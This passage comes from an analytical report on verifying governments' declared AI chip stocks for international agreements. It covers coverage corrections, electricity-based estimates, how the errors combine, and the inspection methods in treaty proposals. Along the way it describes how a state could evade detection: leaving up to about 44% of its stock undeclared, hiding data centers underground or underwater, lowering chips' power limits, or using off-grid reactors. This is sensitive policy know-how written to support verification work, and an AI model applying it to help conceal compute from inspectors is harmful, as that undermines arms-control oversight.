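To correct for the missing sites, an analyst divides the known capacity by the coverage. If the known sites held 1 million H100e, the corrected total would be 2.2 million, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 million from uncertainty in the coverage alone. Coverage can change quickly as a survey grows. Earlier in 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate that the identified sites held only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. At that coverage, an analyst would have multiplied the known total by 6.7, compared with 2.2 in December.

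A more basic problem is that the correction depends on chip sales. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the computing capacity of its known sites by a worldwide total based on its sales database. Dividing the known capacity by that coverage therefore gives the sales-based total again. If Epoch AI had underestimated every site by 20%, its coverage figure would also be 20% too low, and the two errors would cancel. The corrected world total therefore doesn't depend on how accurately anyone measured the sites' power.

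Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the sales figures mainly from companies' earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and media reports. The known sites' 20.4 GW is 68% of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This percentage isn't an independent check on coverage, because the 30 GW comes from the same sales data. It also compares sites operating in late 2026 with chips sold by the end of 2025.

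Coverage could be estimated without sales records if two teams searched for sites independently. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If one team found 60 sites, the other found 50, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 (60 × 50 / 30). The method assumes that a site found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is probably false for data centers, because both teams would tend to find the famous ones and miss the secret ones, which would make the estimate too low.

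An analyst also can't assume that worldwide coverage applies to a particular country. Epoch AI's database is mostly American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to improve global balance. If coverage in China were 20%, an analyst who used the worldwide figure of 46% would estimate less than half of China's true capacity. The database leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

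Smuggling makes the correction less reliable for a country than for the world. A smuggled NVIDIA chip should still appear in the company's worldwide sales, but under a buyer in another country. Epoch AI's estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to correct for. A coverage figure describes how well a search finds sites when most owners aren't hiding them. If a government built a secret site, the true coverage of that country would fall, but the analyst would have no reason to change the estimate.

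### Starting from national consumption

An analyst can also estimate the national total from the electricity used by all of a country's data centers, without finding individual sites. Suppose they use 100 TWh a year, of which 30% goes to AI. According to Epoch AI, the average power consumption of AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity. If it is 70%, and the worked example's other assumptions hold, the 30 TWh used for AI would power about 2.6 million H100s.

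The estimate for Ireland depends heavily on the share of data-center electricity used for AI, because the metered total covers all computing. If AI used 10% of the 7.66 TWh that Irish data centers consumed in 2025, the same calculation would give 66,000 H100s, while a share of 30% would give 198,000.

Subtracting all other uses from a country's total electricity consumption is even less practical, because AI is such a small part of the total (about 2% in the United States). An analyst who overestimated all other American consumption by 1% would underestimate AI consumption by about half.

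One advantage of using national electricity statistics is that they include hidden data centers connected to the grid, even those that satellite analysts have missed. A site with its own power plant would be left out unless the statistics included private generation. The government being tested may also publish the statistics, so an inspector would need a way to check them.

This calculation usually relies on chip sales data too, first to estimate the AI share and then the chip generation. Estimates based on a company's disclosed power use also rely on sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting OpenAI's annual power figures into computing capacity by assuming that each year's new chips match the mix that NVIDIA sold. This is reasonable for a company that mostly uses NVIDIA chips, but a government with a secret supply could have a different mix.

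### How the errors combine

Errors in these estimates are easiest to express as factors. Only site power has a published range, Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The other ranges here are illustrations based on the disagreements described in earlier sections:

| Term | 80% range, as a factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| AI share | 1.3 | Illustration |
| Chip generation (H100e per megawatt) | 1.6 | Illustration |
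| Occupancy | 1.25 | Illustration |

If all four errors pointed the same way, an estimate for one site would be off by a factor of 3.6 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.6 × 1.25). Independent errors partly cancel. Since the errors multiply, the way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor, square it, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.336² + 0.262² + 0.470² + 0.223²) = 0.673

Converting back from the logarithm gives a factor of about 2.0. A site with an estimated 50,000 H100e would have an 80% range of roughly 25,000 to 100,000. Chip generation contributes almost half of the sum under the square root. Site power contributes a quarter, so a perfect power measurement would only reduce the factor from 2.0 to 1.8.

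Errors that differ from site to site partly cancel when many sites are added up. If an analyst overestimates the cooling at one campus and underestimates it at another, the total may be nearly right. If the power estimates for 50 equal sites have independent errors of a factor of 1.4 each, the error in the total is a factor of about 1.05.

The other three errors may not average out, because analysts tend to make the same assumptions at every site. If analysts think a country's operators have newer chips than they do, the estimate will be too high at every site. An error in an occupancy rate taken from a national survey would also affect every site. If these errors are fully shared across sites, the factor for all 50 sites together falls only to about 1.8.

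Real sites differ greatly in size, so their errors cancel out less than they would across the same number of equal sites. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 28% of its IT power, and Colossus 2 alone has 8%. If those five are counted at their listed power and the other 94 are assumed equal, errors across the 99 sites would average out about as well as across 45 equal ones. Assuming 50 equal sites is therefore a fair approximation for a database like this, but a smaller country might have only a handful of large sites, and errors would then cancel out less.

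Power errors may also be partly shared across sites. If the cooling model overestimates a common type of chiller, it will do so wherever that chiller appears. If half of the squared power error were shared, the national factor would be 1.9 instead of 1.8.

Uncertainty about coverage adds to the uncertainty in the national total. Epoch AI's 90% range for coverage, 30% to 79%, is equivalent to an 80% range of roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If an analyst could estimate coverage independently but no more precisely than that, the uncertainty in the national total would rise to a factor of about 2.0, the same as for a single site.

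Starting from national consumption is not much better. It avoids the errors in occupancy and coverage but requires a load factor. If total consumption is known exactly, the load factor has an 80% range of 60% to 80%, and the errors in AI share and chip generation are the same as before, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. If total consumption is as uncertain as the published range for American data centers in 2023 (120 to 195 TWh), the factor rises to 1.8.

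The two routes could easily share the same wrong assumptions about AI share and chip generation, and averaging their results would not remove those shared errors. Errors in these two assumptions alone could put the total off by a factor of 1.7. Agreement between the routes would therefore be weak evidence that the total was right.

### The smallest omission that shows

Suppose a country has 1 million H100e and the inspector's estimate is exactly right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.8, the low end of the range is about 556,000. The government could therefore leave up to about 44% of its stock out of its declaration and stay within the range.

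The result depends mainly on how many of the errors are shared between sites:

| Assumptions for 50 equal sites | Factor | Smallest omission that shows |
|---|---|---|
| All errors differ between sites | 1.1 | 9% |
| Half of each squared error in AI share, chip generation and occupancy is shared | 1.5 | 34% |
| Those three errors are fully shared | 1.8 | 44% |
| The same, plus coverage error | 2.0 | 50% |

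The top row shows what an inspector could gain by learning what each building holds. National averages can't provide that information, and getting it would probably take many visits.

Even the 44% is optimistic, because it assumes that the estimate equals the true value. The estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so if exactly 44% of the stock were missing, the test would catch the government only half the time. For a 90% chance of catching it, about 69% would have to be missing.

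The test would also produce false alarms. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the low end is above the true number, so an inspector would wrongly suspect one honest government in ten. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require widening the range from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.9, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A government could then leave out up to about 65% of its stock without being detected, even if the estimate were exactly right.

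These margins are far too large for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A hidden stock of 440,000 H100e running at full speed could in principle perform that many in under 40 minutes.

The calculation is in H100e, so it depends heavily on the chip generation. A declared number of chips is somewhat easier to test, because many current accelerators need similar amounts of power even though their performance differs. The H100, GB200, TPU v7 and Huawei's 910C and 950DT all need between about 1.4 and 2.1 kW of IT power per chip. If a country used only these, the national factor would be about 1.5 and the smallest detectable omission would be about a third. The government could still hide computing capacity by replacing old chips with the same number of better ones.

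### Comparing lists of sites

An inspector can learn more by asking a country for a list of sites as well as a total number of chips. If a satellite image shows an AI data center that isn't on the list, the inspector knows the declaration is incomplete without having to estimate the number of chips. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the International Atomic Energy Agency already compares satellite images with what governments report about their nuclear activities, and uses the images to plan inspections.

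This comparison can reveal much smaller omissions than the national total can. Suppose a country has 50 equal sites and its government leaves five of them, a tenth of the stock, off the list. A search with a 46% chance of finding each missing site has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 46% is Epoch AI's coverage, used here for illustration. It measures computing capacity, not the number of sites, and a government would presumably leave out the sites it thought were hardest to find. If the chance per site were 10%, the search would find at least one of the five 41% of the time.

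Splitting a large stock of chips among many small sites makes each site harder to recognize but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that trains a model across 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They expect a state to be able to hide each cluster. But if inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance would be 18%. These figures assume that finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another. A concealment method that worked at one site might work at all of them, which would make inspectors less likely to find any.

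Some sites on the inspector's own list will turn out not to be AI data centers. Visits can identify these, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center. But the number of inspections may be limited. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 a year. At that rate, visiting 50 sites once would take almost three years, so power records and images would help inspectors decide where to go first.

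A government could list every building but understate what is inside. Small sites could also be missing from both the government's list and the satellite analysts' list, since analysts may not recognize data centers below about 10 MW.

### Checking one site with a declared chip type

If the declaration gives the model and number of chips at each site, inspectors can test it building by building. Knowing the chip model removes the largest error in the single-site calculation. The remaining errors in power, AI share and occupancy combine to a factor of 1.6, so 38% of the site's chips would have to be undeclared before the low end of the estimate exceeded the declaration. If inspectors had also confirmed that the building was full and used only for AI, the only remaining error would be Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for site power, and an omission of 29% would be enough.

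A meter on the IT equipment can work even better. Suppose a government declares 30,000 GB200 GPUs at a site and no other computing equipment beyond the usual networking and storage. With Epoch AI's combined overhead of 1.74, that equipment should draw at most 62.6 MW. If the meter records a peak of 80 MW, the declaration must be incomplete. The extra 17.4 MW could power at least 8,300 more GPUs, or 22% of the combined total.

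The smallest share of omitted servers that a meter can reveal depends on how close the servers come to their rated power. The highest reading for any H100 server in Newkirk and colleagues' data was 86% of its rated power. If a whole cluster reached that level at once, the meter would reveal an omission of more than 14%. In the inference hall that Wilkins and colleagues simulated, power peaked at only 63% of the rated total, so more than 37% of the servers would have to be omitted. An operator could hide more servers by lowering the chips' power limits.

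Inspectors would still have to confirm the chip type and make sure no power bypassed the meter. Checking the building's design would help with both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could similarly compare a data center's plans with its actual halls and power cables.

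These checks work best together. A government could pass the site check by moving its undeclared chips to another building, but it would then have to keep that building out of the images and electricity records.

### What verification proposals ask of power and imagery

Proposals for international agreements mostly use power records and images to find hidden sites, and rarely to count chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance and five include aerial surveillance. They classified both, along with power monitoring, as methods for detecting hidden capacity.

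*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests converting the energy that reaches a data center into an approximate number of operations, which would show whether the site is above an agreed size, but says this conversion needs more research. It considers infrared imagery particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, although its list of evasion techniques includes putting the data center underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. The proposal relies on several imperfect methods to cover one another's gaps.

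Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical about searching for buildings, partly because hardware improvements keep reducing the power needed for the same computing. They also point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could power a secret project without the civilian grid. They would monitor both data-center construction and chips, but expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable.

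The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives imagery and power a larger role, at least for big sites. It starts with mandatory reporting and uses other evidence to check the reports. The table shows how useful its writers consider each method for international verification, alongside their estimate of how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Time to reach the limit |
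|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | Not listed as useful | 12 days |
| 100 | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful | 117 days |

A cluster of 1,000 H100e could break the treaty's training limit in less than two weeks but is too small for power monitoring to help, so the draft also relies on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, even for the two largest cluster sizes, presumably because a government has better ways to find large data centers at home.

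*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as supplementary, because a government could evade them or because they can't fully handle any part of verification alone. It favors accounting for AI computing directly rather than through electricity, which has so many other uses. Evasion might still expose a government in other ways. For example, hiding a data center underwater could require help from one of the few companies with experience building them, and someone there might reveal the project.

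Power measurements matter more in that proposal once inspectors know where the chips are. Sensors on individual chips, or on whole racks if larger errors are acceptable, would record the hardware's power draw. Inspectors would then check whether that draw is consistent with the declared work. This is much closer to the site check with a declared chip type than to a national estimate, and it requires the host government's cooperation.

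Koopmanschap and Barten would use satellite images as a first filter and power records to narrow down the candidates. They think finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the relevant sites get smaller. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stock only when a country joined. Koopmanschap and Barten also use sales records to put a rough limit on that stock. Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data, and they expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of the world's stock, compared with the 44% that a power-based national estimate could miss. However, tracing a chip's owner doesn't show where the chip is.

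None of these proposals appears to give an error rate for estimating a country's chips from power or images. The treaty uses words rather than numbers for its ratings, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90% confidence only as an example of what a verifier might accept. The closest figure is Joshua Clymer's result with an image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten use only for buildings that nobody has deliberately hidden.
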